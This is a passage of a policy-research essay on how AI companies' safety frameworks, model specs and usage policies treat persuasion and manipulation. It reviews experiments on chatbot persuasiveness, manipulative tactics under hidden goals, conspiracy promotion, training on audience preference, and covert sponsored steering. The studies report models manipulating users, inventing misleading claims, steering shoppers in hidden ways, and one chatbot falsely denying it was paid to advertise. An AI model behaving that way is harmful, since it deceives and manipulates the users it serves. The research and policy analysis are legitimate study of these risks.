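OpenAI's promise to keep stronger safeguards than a rival means little if the rival has almost none. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and the rival launching at 1, OpenAI could drop to 2 and still be the more protective company. Whether it may do so depends on OpenAI's own judgement of the overall risk. The duty to announce the change is stronger, because outsiders can at least see whether OpenAI has made an announcement.

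When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considers whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI's policy does not require the company to acknowledge this publicly.

Some of the public criticism overstated the clause. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards in that situation, but not to remove them. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, said in a LinkedIn message that the clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom. OpenAI says it wrote the last condition to avoid such a race.

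#### Whether the clause can apply to persuasion

As written, OpenAI's clause on adjusting safeguards can't apply to persuasion. It covers High and Critical capability in a tracked category, and persuasion has had no such levels since April 2025, so there are no required safeguards for OpenAI to adjust.

OpenAI therefore has more freedom to follow a rival on persuasion than on biological weapons. If a competitor started selling its chatbot to political campaigns, OpenAI could lift its restrictions without having to confirm anything about the rival, explain its reasons or remain the stricter of the two. Anyone comparing the old and new usage policies would notice the change but might never learn that a competitor had prompted it.

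Even if OpenAI tracked persuasion again, the reasoning behind the clause would apply to only some kinds of it. Someone who wants help with a weapon or a covert propaganda campaign can go to whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so one careless company may determine most of the risk. That reasoning fails when a company steers its own customers. If a rival steers its 100 million users, OpenAI's users are unaffected. OpenAI would have reason to expect lost revenue, but it would still harm a whole new group of people by doing the same.

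#### Revisions since 2025

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after a security incident and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra was close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company was still applying the existing framework in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, the first to do so, and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

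Tracking a risk can thus have real consequences for an important product. No level of persuasive ability would have triggered the same process.

### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour over the course of its interactions with them in identified high-stakes contexts. It must also be reasonable to expect extra harm on a severe scale as a result.

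A chatbot that talks shoppers into buying a sponsor's novel doesn't meet that definition, because choosing a novel is not a high-stakes decision. A chatbot that changes how people treat an illness might. A small effect on many people is harder to classify. Moving every voter by one point on a 100-point scale could decide a close election, but it would hardly count as a substantial change in any one person's beliefs.

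Google DeepMind still treats the threshold as exploratory in version 3.1, from April 2026, so it may revise the threshold as research on measuring manipulation develops. The company can still release a model that reaches the threshold. Before general release, it must prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and a corporate governance body must find the case adequate. As with OpenAI's framework, the company both sets the standard and judges whether it has met it.

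Google DeepMind's framework also has a version of a competitor clause. In the February 2025 edition, the company warned that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one company adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same.

The addition is evidence that a company can make a commitment on manipulation while competing, since Google faces many of the same rivals as OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that a company will give up revenue, because few profitable products would come close to a threshold that requires severe harm in a high-stakes setting, and ordinary advertising wouldn't.

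### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if it could not make a dangerous model adequately safe, whatever its competitors were doing. This was the best-known promise of restraint in the industry, but Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

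Anthropic gave competition as a reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

This is the logic of the payoff table in the previous section, except that Company A steers because it earns more by doing so, while Anthropic argues that holding back alone would be worse for everyone. That argument is plausible for a race to build the most powerful AI, where the leading company's habits may matter a great deal. It would be much less convincing as a reason to accept advertising, because users don't benefit when their own chatbot starts to steer them because another company's does.

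"Appendix A: Commitments Related to Competitors" sets out how Anthropic's conduct depends on what its rivals do. Under the rewritten policy, the company promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It also promises to delay development if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

OpenAI's clause describes when the company may do less because a rival is careless. Anthropic's approach also describes when the company will do more, which is when it is far enough ahead to do so. Such a promise could help two companies that would each hold back if they were sure the other would too, as in the model by Choi and colleagues. But it depends on Anthropic's own view of who is ahead, and in a close race every company can honestly believe that it isn't far enough ahead to do more.

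The thresholds in Anthropic's policy concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and AI that automates research. Anthropic has no threshold for persuasive ability that would delay a model's release, so its commitments on persuasion come from its rules for Claude's behaviour and its usage policy.

### Meta and xAI

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, but not persuasion. It has still influenced persuasion policy elsewhere. OpenAI says Meta's framework helped inform its five criteria, and Mowshowitz says the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable came from Meta. When companies copy each other's standards, a narrow definition of harm can spread through the industry without any company saying competition forced it to adopt one.

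xAI, the maker of Grok, focused its August 2025 risk framework on malicious use and loss of control. The framework had no threshold for persuasion, but it limited dishonesty by requiring that a model lie in fewer than half of the cases in a test that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise treat as true. A model with a perfect score on that test could still steer users, because a chatbot can favour a sponsor without saying anything false.

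### Rules for how models behave

Safety frameworks deal mostly with catastrophes, while the rules for model behaviour bear more directly on ordinary chats. OpenAI moved persuasion partly into its Model Spec, which contains its rules for model behaviour, so the strength of that document matters more than it did before 2025.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) sets "red lines" for every use of its models. One of them rules out using the models to manipulate or exclude people, whether individually or on a large scale, to weaken their autonomy, or to reduce their part in civic life. Mowshowitz reports in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that an earlier version had a top-level rule against helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. The red line is broader because it isn't limited to politics, but it may not cover a truthful, well-chosen argument for a sponsor's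 product.

Below the red lines, OpenAI's instructions outrank those of developers (the businesses that build on the model), and developers' instructions outrank users'. OpenAI's own rules also differ in how easily they can be overridden. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, only OpenAI can change a system rule, and even an implied preference can override a guideline.

A retailer is a developer under this scheme, so if it tells its shopping assistant to favour certain brands, that instruction outranks the shopper's wish for neutral advice unless a higher rule forbids it. OpenAI explains that it gives developers broad latitude, "trusting that those who impose overly restrictive rules" on users will be less competitive. Relying on competition to protect users is reasonable when they run into the bad rule, such as a refusal to discuss rival products, but much less reasonable when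 the rule is a hidden instruction to promote a brand, since the shopper may never discover it.

OpenAI makes stronger promises about its own consumer products. It says ChatGPT users should be able to learn the important rules behind the model's behaviour, and that customisation should never override principles above the guideline level. It encourages developers to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a book recommendation therefore has more protection on paper than someone who asks a bookshop's AI assistant that runs on the same model.

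#### The October 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI also added a default on supporting human agency.

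The new value fits well with a ban on steering, but the rules on who can override what are much the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the red lines unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. Objectivity remains a strong default. According to 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, a Taiwanese news report, users and developers can still explicitly ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not adopt one just because it guesses the user would like it.

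That last rule works against flattery, but it does not stop a business from instructing its assistant to take a side.

The new version also warns against subtler influence. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it says that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may mention that they might regret it, but the user decides whether to send it.

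#### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on character and judgement, while OpenAI relies on rules. Mowshowitz thinks this contrast has widened. Anthropic wants Claude to be even-handed by default on contested political questions, which means Claude should represent different views fairly, use neutral words and generally not volunteer its own opinion. Business customers can adjust this, for example to build a debate-practice tool that argues one side.

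The constitution also says more generally that Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses, and that wanting to hide how it is influencing someone is a warning sign. Businesses may restrict what Claude does, but they may not turn it against the basic interests of the people it talks to, for instance by having it create false urgency. Anthropic also says its own commercial interests should get no special weight when Claude informs or advises people.

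This is closer to a ban on steering for the provider's benefit than anything in the safety frameworks. It would forbid Claude from playing down bad news about Anthropic even if every statement it made was true. But it is an instruction for training a model, and audits would have to check whether Claude and its competitors follow their rules in practice.

### Usage policies and influence operations

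An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert attempt to change public opinion, such as a network of fake accounts that all support the same candidate. The major companies prohibit customers from using their models for deceptive campaigns of this kind, though their wording differs. OpenAI restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and says it investigates misuse and disrupts influence operations. Google prohibits misleading claims about democratic processes. Meta forbids using its Llama models for disinformation, but anyone can download those models and run them on their own computers, where Meta cannot monitor their use.

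Anthropic bans influence operations and election interference too, but in September 2025 it relaxed its rules on politics. It had prohibited lobbying and campaign content in general. It now allows legitimate political work but prohibits uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes or target individual voters. The new rule is closer to the distinction between persuasion and manipulation, and it also lets Anthropic sell to more political customers. Both could have been reasons for the change.

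A company gives up little by banning influence operations, because covert propagandists are a small and embarrassing group of customers and governments want them stopped. It gives up more if it bans all campaign work, since parties and advocacy groups have large budgets. None of these policies stops the provider itself from accepting payment to recommend a product, even though experiments have so far found the largest effects in that use and the commercial temptation is strongest there.

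### Reading competition's influence from the documents

The clearest evidence that competition weakens promises is Anthropic's explanation for rewriting its policy. The company had built much of its reputation on caution, and it put that reputation at risk by saying it could no longer act alone. But a company that wanted to drop a burdensome promise for other reasons would also have reason to blame its rivals.

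OpenAI gave no such reason for dropping persuasion. Etzioni suspected a concern for revenue, and Marcus thought competitive pressure was behind the company's safety decisions, but neither offered Fortune evidence from inside OpenAI. The timing is at most weak evidence of a commercial motive. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI published version 2 right before it released o3. A High score for persuasion would have blocked o3 under the old rules, but o1 had scored Medium a few months earlier and the definition of High was extremely demanding, so the old rules would probably have allowed the release. A company might also update its framework before a launch simply because it has to reread the framework then.

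Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold in the same year, which weakens a simple explanation based on competition. It doesn't refute that explanation, since the two companies differ in size, revenue and exposure to regulators. To establish cause, outsiders would need internal records of the decision, or a pattern in which a company repeatedly loosens a rule soon after a rival does and tightens it when the rival retreats.

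It is just as hard to tell from the text whether a company complies. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and it said the same of the new version in 2026. Companies can also comply by deciding that a promise doesn't apply. The week OpenAI published version 2 of its framework, it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model. Bogen told Goldman and Kahn that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful new models. Under the framework, OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model is covered when that is unclear.

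## Experiments on how persuasive models are and what training adds

A policy on persuasion matters only if models can persuade people and the company's choices affect how well they do it. Even then, one company's restraint may achieve little if anyone who wants a persuasive model can get one elsewhere.

### What makes a model persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults chat with 19 models about 707 political issues. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive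 conversation.

Opinions moved by 9.4 points in the average condition. Talking to GPT-4o had a 41% larger effect than reading a 200-word message it had written, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

The experiments varied four things that might make a model more persuasive: its size, its post-training, its prompt, and the information it was given about the participant.

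| What changed | Comparison | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Ordinary post-training | GPT-4o from March 2025 against GPT-4o from August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Post-training for persuasion | Open models with and without a system that picks the most persuasive reply | 2.3 |
| Prompting | "Use facts and evidence" against "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
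| Personalisation | With and without information about the participant | 0.4 |

Persuasiveness rose steadily with size among open models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way, but not reliably among models that companies had post-trained themselves. The newer GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5, which is probably much larger, moved them by 10.5. The 3.5-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o is slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

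Nobody outside OpenAI knows what changed between those versions, and the company may not have been trying to make the model more persuasive. A policy that only forbids training a model to be more persuasive would not cover an increase that is a side effect of other training. To detect such an increase, a company would have to measure persuasion before each release, which OpenAI's framework has not required since April 2025.

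The researchers tried two ways of training models to be more persuasive. Fine-tuning models (giving them further training) on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations produced no significant gain. It worked better to add a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's mind. The chatbot wrote at least 12 drafts of each reply and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This method added much less to commercial models, about 0.6 points, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter.

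Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best of the eight prompting strategies. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Personalisation never added more than a point, even when the researchers built it into training. A company's promise not to use personal data for political persuasion may be valuable for privacy, but this evidence suggests the company would give up little influence by making it.

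### The cost in accuracy

Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points. They used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

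False claims seem to be a by-product of this approach and may not be what persuades people. When the researchers told one large open model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. At least on ordinary political issues, then, a company could train its model to be more truthful without making it much less persuasive. A rule against false claims would give users more accurate information but might do little to limit the model's influence.

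The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the best model, prompt, training and personalisation. Opinions would move by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who were initially opposed. About 30% of the model's claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

The models are clearly persuasive enough that companies have something to restrain, but these figures come from paid participants who knew the conversation would be about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have such long political discussions. In the eight-week field experiment, stealth persuasion moved views by only about a point.

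### What small open models can do

One of the open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, has 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and models of this size can run on a laptop. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the reward model raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive system.

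If OpenAI had decided in 2025 that the newer GPT-4o, with its 11.8-point effect, was too persuasive to release, a political campaign could still have used Meta's small model and got roughly three-quarters of the effect. Meta couldn't have recalled the copies people had already downloaded. The comparison of effects is rough because the two figures come from different experiments.

Building such a system is harder than downloading Llama, however. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on conversations that people had with GPT-4o. OpenAI could refuse to let customers fine-tune its models for this purpose, and a campaign would then have to build its reward model from an open model. The experiments did not test how well that would work.

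It would also need data on which replies change minds. Paying people $20 an hour for 56,283 ten-minute conversations would cost about $190,000. A well-funded campaign or a government could afford that, but most individuals could not.

One provider's restraint can therefore make persuasion more expensive and somewhat weaker for outsiders, but it can't stop them from getting the ability. This limit doesn't apply to how a company treats its own users.

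### Models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a campaign would gain anything by replacing its staff with chatbots, which averages from chatbot conversations don't show. Its four studies, supported by the UK AI Security Institute, involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants chatted by text with either a person or a commercial model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI, without being told which. The conversations in the first three studies were about ten UK policy questions.

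The human persuaders included debaters who had competed at world championship level. They chose their issues, did research in advance, practised on real participants and competed for £1,000 bonuses. In a second study, debaters also had a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments. The researchers also tested an AI slowed down and limited to messages about as long as the debaters'.

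| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |
| Champion debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Slowed and shortened AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |

The unrestricted AI moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points. Nineteen professional canvassers, who had typically held around 10,000 conversations, moved opinions by 6.9 points, 5.9 points less than the AI in the same study.

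The restricted AI and the coached debaters were about equally persuasive, which suggests the AI's advantage came from how much it could say. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12.

A provider could impose the same limits on political conversations, which on these figures would remove about 30% of the effect. But participants said they learned less from the restricted AI and enjoyed talking to it less. Competition discourages such limits, because few companies would want to make their chatbot slower and less informative while their rivals' chatbots stayed fast and thorough.

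The fourth study compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Each tried to persuade participants to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Relative to a control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A few months after the donation study, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new donation.

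The set-up probably favoured the AI. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, and they were talking to strangers. A friend, a family doctor or a canvasser who meets people face to face might do better.

Participants were also very poor at noticing false claims, which weakens market discipline. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

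Hackenburg and colleagues add that the companies supplying persuasive AI could gain power even if everyone had equal access to it. Suppose both sides in a referendum use the same company's model. If it argues well for one side and refuses to argue for the other, the company has influenced the result. Even if a refusal to persuade looks like restraint, it is neutral only if the company applies it to both sides.

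The Institute does not let the researchers share most of the transcripts, partly because transcripts labeled with how far each person's opinion moved could be used to train new persuasion models.

### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

In nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured manipulation separately from whether participants changed their minds. The 10,101 participants lived in the UK, the US and India. Some discussed a public policy, others divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and others chose between two invented food supplements.

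The researchers compared three conditions. In one, the model had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, it had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive anyone and was given no instruction to manipulate. In the third, participants read one-sided information on cards instead of talking to an AI.

The researchers had another language model check the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of the tested model's replies when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal. The second figure is more relevant to ordinary business use, because a retailer is more likely to tell its chatbot what to sell than to tell it to frighten customers.

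To measure how well the model's influence worked, they looked at whether people's views changed and whether they took actions such as signing a petition or committing part of a bonus. The results depended on the subject:

- **Public policy:** Both versions of the AI changed more minds than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two.
- **Finance:** The AI had its largest effects here. People who talked to either version were also more willing to stake bonus money on their investment plan. Instructions to manipulate made the model better at strengthening views that people already held, but not significantly better at reversing them.
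- **Health:** The AI did worst here. Without instructions to manipulate, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. With them, it was better than the cards at getting people to switch.

The health result may be due more to the cards, which presented the information as reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive, than to the model.

People were less likely to change their views in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them when it maligned other people or groups. These are only correlations. For example, the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

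In the policy conversations, removing the instruction to manipulate cut the rate of manipulative replies by about 70% without a detectable loss of influence. A company could therefore promise to remove most manipulation from political conversations without giving up most of its power to change minds, so a low rate of manipulative replies doesn't show that it has given up much influence. The promise would still be worth making, because people have an interest in not being deceived or frightened even when the manipulation doesn't change what they decide.

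Results for participants in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company that tests its model only on British or American users could misjudge the model's effects elsewhere.

### What a provider's choices can change

The strongest evidence that a company can restrain persuasion on its own service comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each then talked to a model instructed to argue either for or against the theory. Fact-checks rated 91% of the theories false.

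In the first study, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, so the truth had no clear advantage on average. It did have an advantage in producing large changes, since 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

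Trust in AI also rose more among people who had talked to the model promoting the theory. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, their belief in the theory fell below its starting level. Corrections can evidently work very well, but only if someone knows they are needed.

OpenAI's standard safeguards made almost no difference. In the second study, the ordinary GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, and raised belief in it by 11.9 points.

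In the third study, the researchers added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in conversations promoting a theory fell from 22.8% with the ordinary model to 5.9%. The increase in belief fell to 4.6 points, while arguments against the theories worked about as well as before. In 15% of the conversations, the model did not promote the theory, and often ended up arguing against it while laying out the facts.

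This differs from the result on ordinary politics, where extra falsehoods did not make the model more persuasive. The difference is probably because many true facts support each side of a debate about taxes or trains, but far fewer support a false conspiracy theory. Even so, when the model did argue for a conspiracy theory under the accuracy instruction, it kept 64% of the ordinary model's effect by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

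In the final study, Costello and colleagues tested newer models with their standard safeguards and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14 points. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI usually complied.

OpenAI's models thus went from almost always promoting conspiracy theories on request to rarely doing so. GPT-5.2 came out after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its safety framework, so a company can reduce harmful persuasion without a formal threshold for it. The experiment doesn't show which part of the model's training caused the change, or whether OpenAI intended it.

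OpenAI probably gave up very little money by doing this, since few paying customers want a chatbot that promotes conspiracy theories. The wider effect is also limited, because people can use other companies' models instead. GPT-5.2 protects only the people who would otherwise have talked to a misleading chatbot built on it.

Participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Encouragingly, arguments against the theories made people much less willing to share posts supporting them, while arguments in favour had little effect. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, although the researchers measured only intentions to share, not actual posting.

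### Training models to win customers and votes

In the conspiracy experiments, researchers told the models to mislead people. Commercial pressure could also make models misleading without such instructions, if companies train them on what sells. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories.

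The training worked as follows:

1. The model received a factual source, such as a product description, and wrote two competing messages based on it. Its instructions told it to stay truthful.
2. Twenty simulated people compared the messages, explained their thoughts and chose one. GPT-4o mini played all of them, using a different personal profile for each.
3. The researchers trained the model on the message that most of the simulated people preferred. In a second version of the method, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of both messages.

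El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on new products, candidates and stories. GPT-4o checked the messages against their sources for misleading content. The table gives results for the version that also learned from the audience's thoughts. A win rate of 50% would mean training had made no difference.

| Setting | Model | Win rate against the original | Misleading messages before training | After training |
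|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading content increased in five of the six rows. In one sales pitch, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In a post about a bombing, it gave the death toll as 80 instead of at least 78. Training also made campaign messages more populist, for example by presenting opponents as a threat to the Constitution.

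The paper reports these changes in relative terms, which makes some of them sound larger than they are. Its "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is Llama's increase from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. The summary pairs that figure with a 6.3% increase in sales, but the two numbers come from different versions of the training. Qwen's increase on social media is much larger, from about 17 misleading posts in a thousand to 48.

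#### The objection that the audiences were simulated

The shoppers in this experiment are simulated, so they can't discover that the case isn't silicone, return it and leave a bad review. An invented detail can therefore make a pitch more attractive but can't hurt the seller later. El and Zou acknowledge that training on real sales might penalize some of these inventions.

The researchers did test whether real people shared the simulated audience's preferences. In 925 comparisons between product descriptions by the original and trained Llama models, people preferred the trained model's description 56.2% of the time, almost exactly the rate in the simulation. That is good evidence that the training made sales pitches more appealing. It doesn't answer the objection about dishonesty, because participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy and had no chance to find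 out that a claim was false.

The results also depended on how El and Zou simulated the audience. When they described audience members by demographic facts such as age and income instead of personal biographies, misleading sales pitches and populist messages still increased on average. Election disinformation did not increase, and harmful encouragement on social media fell slightly. The increase in misleading sales pitches is therefore better supported than a general claim that competition makes models dishonest.

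The experiment shows how a written rule can fail when the training rewards something else. The instruction to be truthful stayed in place throughout, but the researchers selected messages only for their appeal. A company that trains a shopping assistant on completed purchases would face the same problem unless it also checked for honesty during training and rejected misleading messages even when they led to sales. Because the experiment included no companies making decisions, it can't show that competition would force one to select messages only for their appeal.

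When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI's system rejected the job because the material was about elections. They met no comparable barrier to training models for sales or social media engagement, which many more businesses would want to do. The block also covered only OpenAI's own models, so El and Zou could still train Qwen and Llama to win votes without asking anyone's permission.

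## Experiments on whether users notice steering and leave

Researchers have measured how often people notice that a chatbot is steering them, but they know much less about whether people who notice then switch to a competitor.

### Shopping for a book

Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random and treated them as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest. Some participants used a search page. Each of the others talked to one of five models, three American (from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and two Chinese (DeepSeek and Qwen). The five models did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were.

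Afterwards, participants said whether they had sensed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The table's last column shows what share of the books they named were sponsored, counting people who sensed no bias as zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly detected |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
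| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only 22.3% of people who talked to the chatbot in the third row sensed any bias. When they did, 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, so the hard part is becoming suspicious at all. The published figures imply that 10 to 12% of people reported bias in the first two rows, where the system only listed sponsored books first. Barely more people, 14.6%, became suspicious of the chatbot that hid its intent.

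Hidden persuasion was less effective, however. Compared with neutral descriptions, open persuasion raised the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points, and hidden persuasion raised it by 14. A company that fears detection might therefore hide its persuasion and accept about 40% of the gain from persuading openly. This fear is a real restraint, but it still leaves the company with a profitable way to steer users.

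Labels had less effect than the researchers expected. In the condition shown in the fourth row, participants knew from the start that the chatbot would promote some books, and they saw a label on each one. The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from zero to about 12 points. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people read the label as a fact about the book, not as a reason to discount what the chatbot told them. Some models presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

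The models' methods help explain why so few people noticed. The models praised the sponsored books, but the best predictors of a shopper choosing one were caveats about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. The models rarely invented anything outright. To catch this kind of steering, a shopper would have to realise that the chatbot had undersold a book she knew nothing about.

People who used a chatbot were also more satisfied than people who used the search page. Participants could swap their book for $1, and about a third kept it whether or not a chatbot had persuaded them to choose it. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had talked to a persuading chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. People seem to mind being steered, but most of those who had kept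 their book didn't mind enough to give it up, and the rest reacted only after they were told.

The experiment covered one shopping session and one cheap product. Regular customers might become more suspicious over time, or more trusting. They would also spend their own money, and might examine a recommendation for a laptop more closely than one for a novel.

### Advertisements inside the answers

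*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a chatbot slips products into its answers to everyday requests from people who, unlike shoppers, aren't trying to choose a product. The 179 participants thought they were helping to assess a chatbot's personality. They asked it for things like a story, a meal plan or a cover letter, then used it as they liked for a few minutes.

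One group used a chatbot without ads. For the other groups, the system guessed each person's interests from the chat, picked a matching product, and had the chatbot work it into its replies, about eight times per conversation. One of these groups also saw a small "Sponsored" link beneath any reply that contained an ad. Within each group, some people used GPT-4o and others used the weaker GPT-3.5.

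Most people who got ads noticed brands in the answers, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. One participant assumed the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Others took the advertising links for references, which made the answers look better sourced. About half of the people shown the "Sponsored" link never noticed it, and only a handful clicked on it.

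People who saw unlabelled ads in GPT-4o's answers rated it more helpful and credible than people who saw no ads did. *Ads That Talk Back* (Tang, Sun and colleagues), the published version of the study, reports that this group also viewed the products 19.1% more positively than any other group did. Yet the ads slightly reduced the quality of the answers. In separate tests with a smaller model, the version with ads got 62.2% of questions right on a broad knowledge test, compared with 64.6% without them. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) puts the loss at 3 to 4% on many tasks. If customers judge an assistant by how helpful it feels, they may reward the company that advertises.

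Participants' opinions worsened once advertising came up in the survey. They called the practice manipulative and intrusive, and some said they felt tricked. They rated GPT-4o lower when its ads were labelled than when they weren't, but still found the labelled version more helpful and credible than the one without ads.

About 18 participants questioned the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop, far more than clicked on the link. One asked whether it was being paid to advertise. The chatbot said no, and the participant later complained that it had lied. Asking is a natural way to check for steering, but it works only if the company has made its chatbot answer truthfully. GPT-4o tended to drop the ads when people objected, but GPT-3.5 was less able to.

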